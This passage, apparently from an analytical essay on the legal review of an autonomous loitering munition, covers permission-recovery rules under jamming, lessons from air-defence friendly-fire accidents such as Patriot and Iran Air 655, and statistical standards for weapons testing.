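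The comparison with a munition is imperfect, because nobody can argue with software that only recognizes trucks. But keeping the small blocking program separate from the recognition software has another benefit. Engineers will probably retrain the recognition software many times as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage, and the rules on area, time and abort orders should not change as a side effect. The blocking program can stay the same through these updates, so the lawyer has less to review again.

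The blocking program needs its own reliable sources for the clock, the munition's position and the operator's orders. It must also check how a command would affect the mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave simulated cars faulty commands that could make them skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of their allowance for the trip. In 108 runs per method, monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of these problems. A monitor that also predicted the effect on the mission raised the success rate from about 44 to 73 per cent and roughly halved violations of restricted areas.

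Similarly, a monitor that checks only whether the munition is flying safely would let it leave the box. Tsai and Hariri's better monitor looked ahead, and the munition's should too. The munition should not begin a dive that would last past the end of the hour. But their monitor detected only about 59 per cent of the mission faults in simulations of cars on a highway, so the study supports the principle more than any particular design.

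### Testing the recovery step

Oktenli's remaining requirement is that testers try to make the weapon regain permissions when it should not. They would expose it to jamming, false signals and decoys, record its permissions throughout the test, and compare the record with the written rules. Testers who checked only whether the weapon hit the right truck could miss a failure, because the weapon might regain permission on bad evidence and then happen to find no target.

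According to Oktenli, Defense Department Manual 5000.101 already calls for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under electronic attack and in degraded states. He argues that the department has not yet explicitly made a system's permission state over time a standard measurement.

### The jamming objection

If the munition disarms when its evidence is poor, an enemy has a reason to jam it continuously. Oktenli raises this objection himself. Jamming could create a sanctuary where the enemy's radars would be safe from such weapons.

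He replies that jamming makes the evidence worse whether or not the weapon's permissions change. Keeping full permission "simply converts uncertainty into permission" and does not defeat the jamming. He wants designers to decide before the mission which permissions survive, a set he calls the "degraded-mode floor". The munition could still navigate, search, follow the truck or return to a chosen area, and pass on information when it had a link. It might also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, while other kinds would need fresh confirmation from outside.

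This is a good answer to anyone who would let the munition attack regardless, but the military disadvantage remains. A munition that follows a working radar for an hour has not destroyed it, and the radar still threatens friendly aircraft. The munition may be able to help another weapon attack, but only if it can report a reliable position. Oktenli adds that intermittent interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. A rule that lets the weapon regain permission easily would therefore give the enemy a cheaper way to influence when it may attack.

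If commanders find the recovery rule too strict, they can ask for another permission state instead of a looser rule for the whole flight. For example, the munition might attack without a link in the western farmland, far from the town, if the receiver, the camera and a non-satellite position fix all supported the attack. The lawyer would have to review this state separately, because the operator could no longer cancel an attack after learning something new. If the lawyer approved only attacks with a working link, the software should not contain this state.

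### Questions for the developer

The reviewer does not need to understand the electronics to ask useful questions about recovery. Some answers should cause concern even before testing begins.

| Question | An answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Which actions remain available after each kind of failure? | "It enters degraded mode" |
| What restores permission to attack? | The reading that removed it has crossed back over the same limit |
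| Can anything cancel an abort order? | A restart, or a newer message |
| Do wrong readings tend to come in groups? | Only an average error rate |
| What do the two sensors have in common? | One program interprets both, and nobody has tested whether they fail together |
| What cancels a permission that the munition has already earned? | Only the end of the mission |
| How many times can it recover by itself in one flight? | There is no limit |
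| How long does a healthy weapon take to recover? | Nobody has measured it |
| What happens if it never recovers? | It circles until the fuel runs out |

If the developer cannot answer these questions convincingly, the reviewer can recommend a simpler rule, under which only an operator with a working link may restore the munition's permission to attack once it is lost. This would prevent some good attacks, particularly under jamming. But the reviewer would then have to examine an operator's decision and the information available to the operator, instead of a set of sensor thresholds that nobody can yet justify.

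## What air-defence accidents tell a reviewer to look for

Air-defence systems have worked at or near machine speed for decades. After some of their worst mistakes, investigators published what the software did, what the crew knew and what somebody could have noticed earlier. Requiring a person to restore a weapon's permission to fire does not remove the risk of a mistaken attack. In April 2003, a US Army officer unknowingly restored several missile launchers' permission to fire, and one of them shot down a US Navy jet.

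A reviewer reading these inquiries should separate faults in the engagement logic from false or missing inputs, because the remedies differ. Some crews also misunderstood which mode their system was in, and some made errors that no software review would have prevented. Most of the accidents had several of these causes.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic logic to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely. The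 Army told crews not to use automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot in 1984. It changed that policy with the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left operators too little time to manage each step.

On 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As one began its descent, a Patriot crew's display wrongly showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and at 23:48 GMT the interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing both airmen.

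The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry's findings. It describes a crew who chose to launch, but does not name the battery's engagement mode. The software correctly applied its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, and the descending Tornado met them. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

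A reviewer could have found this fault by asking which friendly aircraft would meet the criteria during an ordinary flight. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, cites Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had already revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training.

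The battery also lacked information that could have helped it identify the Tornado. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it, possibly because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of which aircraft were nearby.

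The logic counted the missing reply as evidence of a hostile missile, which breaks the rule that an "unknown" should never turn a refusal into an attack. An air-defence system cannot follow that rule strictly, because a real missile never replies. But its designers can decide how much a missing reply should count when the battery has not loaded one of the codes.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the air-defence crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The Army had trained the crew to fire early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry partly blamed those rules for not protecting friendly aircraft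 from this mistake.

The American policy group ARI puts the time from detection to impact in this accident at less than ten seconds. The British inquiry's figure of about a minute is more credible, because the inquiry had the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries. The difference matters because ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before most autonomous attacks. The Patriot crew had about twelve times that long, but nearly everything they could see pointed to the wrong conclusion.

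### The order to get ready

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders introduced a safeguard: they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Hawley describes how this failed on the night of 2 April. Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead, killing White as he flew back to his aircraft carrier. *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet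 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a user-submitted Aviation Safety Network entry, gives the time as 00:45 local on 3 April.

The false missile was an input fault. Ding explains that Patriot radars close together and following the same aircraft could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. The battalion officer's order was a different kind of failure, because he either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot that in this mode "ready" amounted to "fire".

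A lawyer could easily have approved the standby rule, because on paper a person had to act before any launch. To find the fault, she would have needed a list of what each command did in each mode. The designers could then have separated the command to prepare a launcher from the command to let it fire. The hypothetical munition could have the same fault if its "resume" command, which the operator expects only to restart the search after an interruption, also restores permission to attack.

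The official finding was less informative. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain the mistake. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the summary took more than 20 months to be released. An Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

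After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a battery can get approval, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Correcting the fault earlier would have been much less disruptive.

### Faults that people already knew about

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its identification equipment performed poorly, according to SpaceNews. The equipment had already caused trouble in training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

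An earlier Patriot failure shows why a known fault can stay in service. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the software less precise the longer the computer ran. According to Ding, specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long periods without a restart.

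A reviewer should ask the developer for a list of unresolved faults and the reason each was left unfixed. If the reason is an assumption about how soldiers will use the weapon, such as "nobody will leave it on overnight", the reviewer should check that assumption with soldiers.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and weapon control, could automate much of an engagement, but the captain decided to fire and turned the firing key himself. The table is based on the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Local time was three and a half hours ahead of GMT, and distances are in nautical miles.

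| Time (GMT) | The airliner | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Takes off; radar detects it 47 miles away at 900 feet | The ship is fighting Iranian gunboats |
| 06:50 | Continues to climb | Crew members report an F-14 fighter after a brief military IFF signal |
| 06:51 | Comes within 28 miles | The ship tells its superiors that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
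| 06:52 | Reaches 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire; radio warnings continue |
| 06:53 | Comes within 16 miles, still climbing | Late in this minute, a crew member begins to report that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Is about 9 miles away, above 13,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | Is 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner |

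The radar data were correct. The airliner was climbing steadily inside its air corridor and sending a civilian IFF code. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and its makers had never claimed it could.

The military signal appeared only briefly, and investigators could not confirm its source. They thought it might have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. The operator had pointed the IFF equipment at the airfield, and its search area did not follow the airliner automatically. If so, a genuine reply was attributed to the wrong aircraft.

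The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. The crew member's own console would have shown the altitude rising. A medical team suggested that, under stress, he had rejected information that did not fit the attack he expected. The captain's senior air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking his own console, and the captain's large screens could not show altitude.

Part of this error probably began in the design. Ding interviewed Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked for the contractor, RCA, in the 1970s. Jaffe had urged the company to display how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers had some good reasons to refuse, including limited screen space and doubts about whether the radar could support the calculation. After the accident, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that the Navy consider a display showing whether an aircraft was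 climbing or descending.

Ding also describes a possible software cause. Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received the Navy aircraft's data. This remains unproven, but a reviewer can ask whether the munition ever reuses a track number and how it warns the operator.

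For a lawyer, the most important fault may have been in the standing guidance. The task force's directives labelled every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The chairman wrote that even without the F-14 report, the airliner would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it as such. After the shootdown, the regional commander ordered the guidance corrected. A lawyer could have objected to the original guidance beforehand, because it treated airliners from a civil airport as enemies by default. She should look for similar defaults in the munition's software, such as a rule that treats any vehicle near a known radar site as military.

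The chairman concluded that the captain had acted reasonably and that Iran bore the main responsibility. A reviewer can use the technical findings without agreeing with him.

### The Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s from the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that one pilot saw the missile rise as he descended towards the carrier. The missile destroyed his aircraft, but nobody suffered major injuries. Another missile narrowly missed the second jet. The crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, according to a Business Insider story republished by Ubirata Online. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

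The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw the danger too late to use it. The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found a series of rapid errors after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary, quoted by SeaWaves, cites a lack of integrated training opportunities.

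A software review should consider failed equipment, though poor training is mostly outside its scope. A reviewer who uses this case should check the investigation for what mode the ship's weapon system was in, what the failed equipment would have shown, and whether the crew's displays made it obvious that this information was missing. Calling the accident human error before knowing those things would be premature.

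The case also resembles the loss of the Tornado 21 years earlier. In both, a crew that was expecting missiles fired at a friendly aircraft descending to land. Every air-defence developer should have to show how its system treats a friendly aircraft returning to land, including one whose IFF has failed.

### From causes to questions

The munition attacks trucks, not aircraft, but similar faults could affect it.

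| Cause | Example from the accidents | Question for the munition's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic | An ordinary descent met the criteria for a missile | Which civilian or friendly vehicles could match the target profile in normal use, and how did you look for them? |
| Faulty inputs | Patriot radars created a missile that did not exist | Can two munitions flying close together give each other false signals? |
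| Misunderstood mode | "Ready" meant "fire" | What does each operator command do in every permission state? |
| Human error | The crew reported a climbing airliner as descending | If the operator's belief contradicts the sensors, what will make that obvious? |

Good answers to all four questions would not prevent every human error. An operator may clearly see a civilian truck, correctly labelled, and still approve the attack because she expects an enemy there. The developer can let the software block her order when its evidence contradicts the order, but this safeguard fails if the evidence is also wrong. The commander's limits should account for crew training and the tendency to trust a machine too much.

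### Fixed rules and learned software

Patriot and Aegis mostly follow rules that programmers wrote. After the Tornado's loss, engineers could compare its flight path with the criteria, see why it matched them and choose narrower limits. The munition's rules on area, time and abort orders work the same way, but its camera software learned from examples to recognize trucks.

ARI argues that learned software fails differently, because nobody wrote its decision rules and it may become unreliable without warning in unfamiliar conditions. Its example is Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system, whose training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Maven's code had no errors, but the system was of little use for monitoring refugees there until its developers added satellite images of the country. Researchers have also made image software mistake a stop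 sign for a speed limit sign by sticking pieces of tape on it.

Engineers can still investigate such a failure. If they have the original image, they can normally reproduce the error by running the same software on it again. But they usually can't get a readable rule that shows which other images will fail. If the munition mistakes a grain lorry for a radar truck, the cause might be the lorry's shape, its shadow or snow on its roof. Retraining the software on more pictures of lorries may correct this mistake but introduce another, so testers have to check the other vehicles again too.

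The reviewer should ask where and in what seasons the developer collected the training images, and what the software does with a vehicle unlike any in those images. Software that chooses the closest match would be worrying, because it might identify an unfamiliar farm machine as a radar truck.

Even when a weapon's rules are fixed, investigators can trace how it applied them only if someone keeps the data. The Vincennes investigators could reconstruct every button press at the command consoles because the ship had recorded them. The munition, however, destroys its own recorder when it attacks, so if its link is down, nobody may ever learn what its camera showed or why it attacked. The developer should say which records would survive. If none would, a lawyer might reasonably refuse to approve attacks without a link.

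### The accidents nobody reports

Accidents are a poor guide to how often a weapon makes mistakes. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, or 18 per cent. Ding counts three out of 12, but he includes the F-16, which Patriot did not fire at. Patriot also appears to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, and such successes are usually investigated much less.

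The 18 per cent is the share of engagements that hit the wrong target. It does not measure the risk to a friendly aircraft flying past a battery, because it leaves out every friendly aircraft that Patriot did not engage. If, to take an invented figure, 20,000 friendly flights had passed within range, two losses would mean a risk of one in 10,000 per flight. A reviewer needs both rates, but accident reports alone do not reliably supply either.

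Accident records also over-represent mistakes against a military's own side. British investigators had the Tornado's wreckage, its flight recorder and the Patriot crew's statements. The Americans who investigated Iran Air 655 could not get the flight recorder, wreckage or passenger list from Iran. If the munition hit a farmer's truck behind enemy lines, the military that fired it might record the attack as a success. Accident reports may therefore understate the errors that matter most to a lawyer.

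Official inquiries can also give too much weight to the crew. Ding observes that military operators usually staff these inquiries and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The Vincennes report mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. But Ding chose his cases to test a theory about software development, so his account may give the crew too little weight.

Near misses would help correct these biases. Hawley heard of several close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, twelve years before the system killed anyone on its own side. The reviewer should ask the developer for records of aborted attacks, false detections and test runs stopped early, including those testers blamed on the operator.

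## How much test evidence is enough

Records of aborted attacks and false detections can show a lawyer how the munition goes wrong, but not how often. To estimate how often, she needs tests in which the testers counted the opportunities for a mistake as well as the mistakes. A report that the munition "performed well in 300 trials" is of little use unless it also gives the test conditions, the software version, the number of runs the testers discarded and their definition of a wrong attack.

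The definition of a wrong attack is partly a legal matter, so she should agree it with the testers before the first flight. A dive on a grain lorry is plainly wrong. A dive on a real radar truck is also wrong if a farm worker is standing beside it, the truck is outside the box, or the operator has sent an abort order, but a tester who scores only hits would record all three as successes. The testers can count dives on decoys in empty fields separately, because such dives waste the munition without endangering anyone.

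### What the American rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires verification (checking that a weapon matches its specification) and validation (checking that the specification suits the intended use). It also requires realistic testing during development and in later operational tests, where troops use the weapon in combat-like conditions. The tests must allow for "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". These rules apply regardless of how the department buys the weapon or whether its central test offices oversee the programme.

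Under the directive, testing should provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. The 2012 version said "ensure", and CNAS calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no number of tests can rule out every failure. The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it gives no figure for an acceptable level. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so a reviewer should check whether any exist for weapons like the munition.

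The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, has more detailed rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The most useful rule for a lawyer requires testers to withhold some data from developers. Developers use one set of data to train the recognition software and another to tune it. They share a third set with the testers so that both can compare results. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves, which must not overlap with the other three and must include unfamiliar examples. For the munition, the fourth set might contain pictures of radar trucks and farm vehicles from a region and season that the developer never used. If the developer has already seen the pictures, a high score may mean only that the software fits those pictures.

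Testers must also examine the software as installed in the weapon. A developer may have to compress the recognition program to fit the munition's small computer, and the compressed version may make different mistakes. The manual also requires testers to evaluate how often the system does something unintended and whether operators notice.

The manual focuses on software that learned from labelled examples, as the munition's camera program did. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so it would not cover a weapon that used a language model to interpret its rules of engagement. The manual sets no pass mark. It evaluates effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality, none of which measures legal compliance, so the lawyer may have to request the count of wrong attacks separately.

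### Choosing an error standard

The law of war sets no numerical error rate. States describe the certainty they require in words, and Sari found that their wording differs. Someone therefore has to set a standard for the munition, and should do so before the tests, because afterwards it will be tempting to set it at whatever the munition achieved.

One possible standard is the performance of a careful person doing the same task. Testers could show trained operators the recordings from the munition's flights and compare their mistakes with the software's. This seems fair, since armies already trust people with such decisions, but the result depends heavily on the person and the conditions. A rested analyst with ten minutes and a second camera drone will do better than a tired operator with six seconds. The comparison should use the best human check that would be feasible on the real mission,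 because the law requires feasible precautions rather than average performance. An overall average can also hide a weakness, because software that does better than people in clear weather but much worse in smoke may still have the better average if most of the tests took place on clear days.

Another benchmark is the record of weapons already in service, such as artillery or a missile that homes in on radars. Commanders would otherwise use these weapons against the same targets, so it matters whether the munition endangers civilians more than they do. But accident records are a poor source of error rates, and the weapons may make different types of error. An artillery shell may land 100 metres from a correctly chosen radar, whereas the munition may precisely hit the wrong vehicle. Matching an older weapon's performance is also a weak defence if that performance was poor.

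A limit based on the commander's planned use starts from the harm that use could cause. Suppose an army plans 200 flights, each ending in one attack. If 1 per cent of attacks are wrong, it should expect two wrong attacks. At 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent. Planners can then decide whether that risk is tolerable where they intend to fly. An area full of farm traffic would need a lower error rate than an empty one.

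This last approach fits the directive best, because the directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. But an army that flies 2,000 missions instead of 200 will have ten times as many wrong attacks at the same rate, so the limit has to account for the number of missions. Staying below the limit also doesn't excuse a known fault. If testers learn that the munition mistakes one model of harvester for a radar, the army has to address that error even if the total is below the limit. The human comparison remains useful as a second requirement, since Sari would normally keep a person involved if that person could feasibly verify targets more reliably than the software.

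### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the testers fly 300 trials and the munition makes no wrong attack. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a munition that errs once in 1,000 attacks will usually complete 300 without a mistake.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 1 per cent, and 3,000 show that it is below about 0.1 per cent.

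The confidence level reflects how often the test would pass a munition that should fail. A munition with a true wrong-attack rate of 1 per cent would pass all 300 trials about 5 per cent of the time. One with a rate of 0.5 per cent would pass about 22 per cent of the time, so passing all 300 trials is weak evidence that the rate is much lower than 1 per cent.

One wrong attack in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would need about 475 trials with only that one mistake to bring it back to 1 per cent. They should exclude a run only for a reason they wrote down beforehand, such as a fault in the test range's own equipment, even if the developer blames the wrong attack on "a known camera problem".

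The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials were really 10 flights with 30 passes each, and that the weather on each flight largely determined how the camera performed. The testers would then have something closer to 10 trials than 300, and 10 clean trials put the rate only below about 26 per cent. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30 per cent, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

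A good overall total can also hide thin evidence for particular conditions. If 3,000 clean trials include 2,900 in clear air and 100 in smoke, the testers can claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent for that mix, but only below 3 per cent for smoke alone. A lawyer considering flights over a burning town needs the figure for smoke.

### When half the targets are wrong

Suppose the munition passes over 1,000 vehicles, 10 of which are enemy radars. Its recognition software finds 95 per cent of radars and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for radars. On average, it correctly identifies 9.5 radars and wrongly identifies 9.9 other vehicles as radars. Slightly more than half of the targets it identifies are wrong, because other vehicles far outnumber radars.

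Some of the manual's required measures show this more clearly than others. Accuracy, the share of all vehicles classified correctly, is about 99 per cent here, but a program that never declared a radar would score the same. Recall, the share of real radars that the software finds, is 95 per cent. Precision, the share of declared radars that are real, is only 49 per cent.

Even precision depends on the mix of vehicles in the test. In a test with 500 radars and 500 other vehicles, the same software would correctly declare 475 of the radars and wrongly declare 5 of the other vehicles to be radars, for a precision of 99 per cent. CNAS (2025) warns more generally that technical scores may not correlate directly with operational performance. The reviewer should have the testers recalculate precision for the traffic that planners expect in the box.

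The munition's table requires two sensors to agree, which could greatly reduce the share of identifications that are wrong. Suppose the second sensor has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent. Both sensors then recognize about 9 of the 10 radars, and both mistake an average of 0.1 of the 990 other vehicles for radars. The share of wrong identifications falls to about 1 per cent, but the munition misses roughly twice as many radars.

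Now suppose 5 of the other vehicles are civilian weather radars on army-style trucks. They look like enemy radars and emit similar signals, so the camera and the receiver both misidentify them every time. Each sensor also makes enough other mistakes that its overall error rate is still 1 per cent.

| Evidence required | Radars correctly declared | Other vehicles wrongly declared | Wrong share of declared targets |
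|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 9.0 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Two sensors, both deceived by the weather radars | 9.0 | 5.0 | 36% |

The separate test reports for the two sensors would be identical in the last two rows. To tell these rows apart, the testers have to run both sensors on the same vehicles and count how often both are wrong together. If the errors are independent, this should happen for 1 in 10,000 ordinary vehicles. By the 3/n rule, confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 such vehicles without a joint mistake. Recordings could supply many of them, but 30,000 pictures of the same 200 lorries would not be enough. The testers should also look for vehicles likely to deceive both sensors, because random traffic may contain none.

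### Recording permission over time

Oktenli wants testers to keep a permission record, which should show when the munition lost permission to attack, when it regained it and on what evidence. The record would reveal near misses that a count of wrong attacks leaves out.

The next table shows an example test flight. Permission returns after ten clear camera checks in a row, and an image stays valid for 2 seconds. The testers release smoke and follow the truck with their own instruments.

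| Minutes and seconds since activation | Permission to attack | Reason the software recorded | What the testers' instruments recorded | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:05.0 | Gained | All eight conditions met | Radar truck in clear view, nobody near it | Correct |
| 21:42.0 | Lost | Last clear image is 2 seconds old | Smoke has covered the truck since 21:40.0 | Correct |
| 21:55.0 | Regained | Ten clear checks in a row | Smoke still covers the truck | Rule followed, but on false evidence |
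| 21:57.4 | Lost | Last apparently clear image is 2 seconds old | Smoke still covers the truck | Ends 2.4 seconds of unjustified permission |
| 22:30.0 | Regained | Ten clear checks in a row | Smoke has gone, nobody near the truck | Correct |
| 22:50.0 | Used | Dive completed | Munition hits the radar truck | Correct target |

An ordinary score sheet would contain only the last row, a success. But for 2.4 seconds the munition had permission to attack when it could not see whether anyone was beside the truck. Circling away may be the only reason it did not dive then.

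Engineers can also use the record to choose the right remedy. If the munition had regained permission after four clear checks, the software would not match the document the lawyer approved, and a programmer could correct the code. Here the software followed the document exactly, so the developer has to change the recovery rule or the sensors. The lawyer should see the proposed change in either case.

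Each entry should also identify the evidence Oktenli would tie the permission to. The testers' column matters most, because a log of only the munition's own readings would show a clear view at 21:55. The munition destroys its recorder when it attacks, so testers need to transmit the log during the flight or use a recoverable version of the munition that turns away at the last moment.

Testers can apply the 3/n rule to recoveries of permission too. If they make the munition lose permission 300 times in independent conditions and it never wrongly regains it, the rate of wrong recoveries is probably below 1 per cent of losses. Ten losses in the same cloud of smoke don't count as ten independent trials.

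The manual already requires testers to collect data on how a system senses its surroundings and processes the associated logic. A lawyer could cite this passage when asking for permission records, although it does not specifically require them.

### Where test results stop applying

A developer can run a million simulated flights. If none ended in a wrong attack, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below 0.0003 per cent, but only under the simulated conditions. Armies still need simulation. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), acknowledges in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is not feasible. It wants simulations checked continuously, including by statistical comparison with physical tests.

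For the munition, testers could fly 50 missions, simulate the same 50 and compare the permission records as well as the hits. Real smoke can cause long runs of wrong readings. If simulated smoke produces only isolated ones, the simulation will make the rule of ten clear checks look far safer than it is.

Some conditions will be missing from both kinds of test. Ten conditions, such as snow, dust and the angle of the sun, with three levels each, make 59,049 combinations. The manual suggests combinatorial testing, which covers interactions between conditions systematically. A few dozen well-chosen flights can include every pair of levels from any two conditions. These flights are good at finding faults, but because testers choose them to cover unusual combinations, they do not give an error rate for ordinary missions. Flights that sample ordinary missions at random can give that rate but may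 never include the rare combination that causes trouble. Testers should report results from the two kinds of flight separately. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that methods are still emerging.

An enemy will also look for conditions that testers missed. After a month of attacks, surviving radar crews may have a good idea of what attracts the munition and what keeps it away. Testers can give a separate team the engagement rules and let it try to provoke a wrong attack. If the team hasn't succeeded after two weeks, that is encouraging, but testers can't use the result to calculate the probability of a wrong attack, because a more skilful team might have succeeded on the first day.

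Finally, old trials may no longer count after the software changes. According to the manual, training the same program repeatedly on the same data may produce different models. If the developer retrains the camera software after 3,000 clean trials, those trials do not show that the new version's error rate is below 0.1 per cent. Trials of the small blocking program may still count if neither that program nor its inputs have changed. Testers can cheaply replay recorded flights through the new camera software to catch some new mistakes, but a recording cannot show where the munition would have flown if the software had made a different decision.

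The same problem arises during a test. If the munition makes a wrong attack on trial 300 and the developer corrects the fault, the testers cannot count the 299 earlier clean trials as trials of the corrected version. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after changes to fielded software, to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse. Whether a change also needs a new legal review is a separate question.

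### The state of the test offices

These methods are useful only if competent people apply them, and the American offices responsible for checking have lost much of their capacity. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed weapons delivery.

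The Pentagon's operational test office had 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Members of Congress who cite the same study put the number before the cuts at 126. The test office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Its staff told the auditors that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also said the staff losses increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. This is their judgment rather than a count of missed faults, but they are well placed to make it. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

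Weapons bought by a faster route get less oversight. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, meant for rapid prototyping and fielding, were on the oversight list, according to GAO figures in an August letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). If an army bought the munition this way, Directive 3000.09's testing rules would still apply, but DOT&E might never examine the results.

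Pressure to move quickly has also grown. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth listing test and evaluation among the "barriers" to AI that the department was "blowing up". A new team may waive requirements not set by statute. The manual is department policy rather than statute, so a reviewer should ask whether anyone has waived part of it for the weapon under review.

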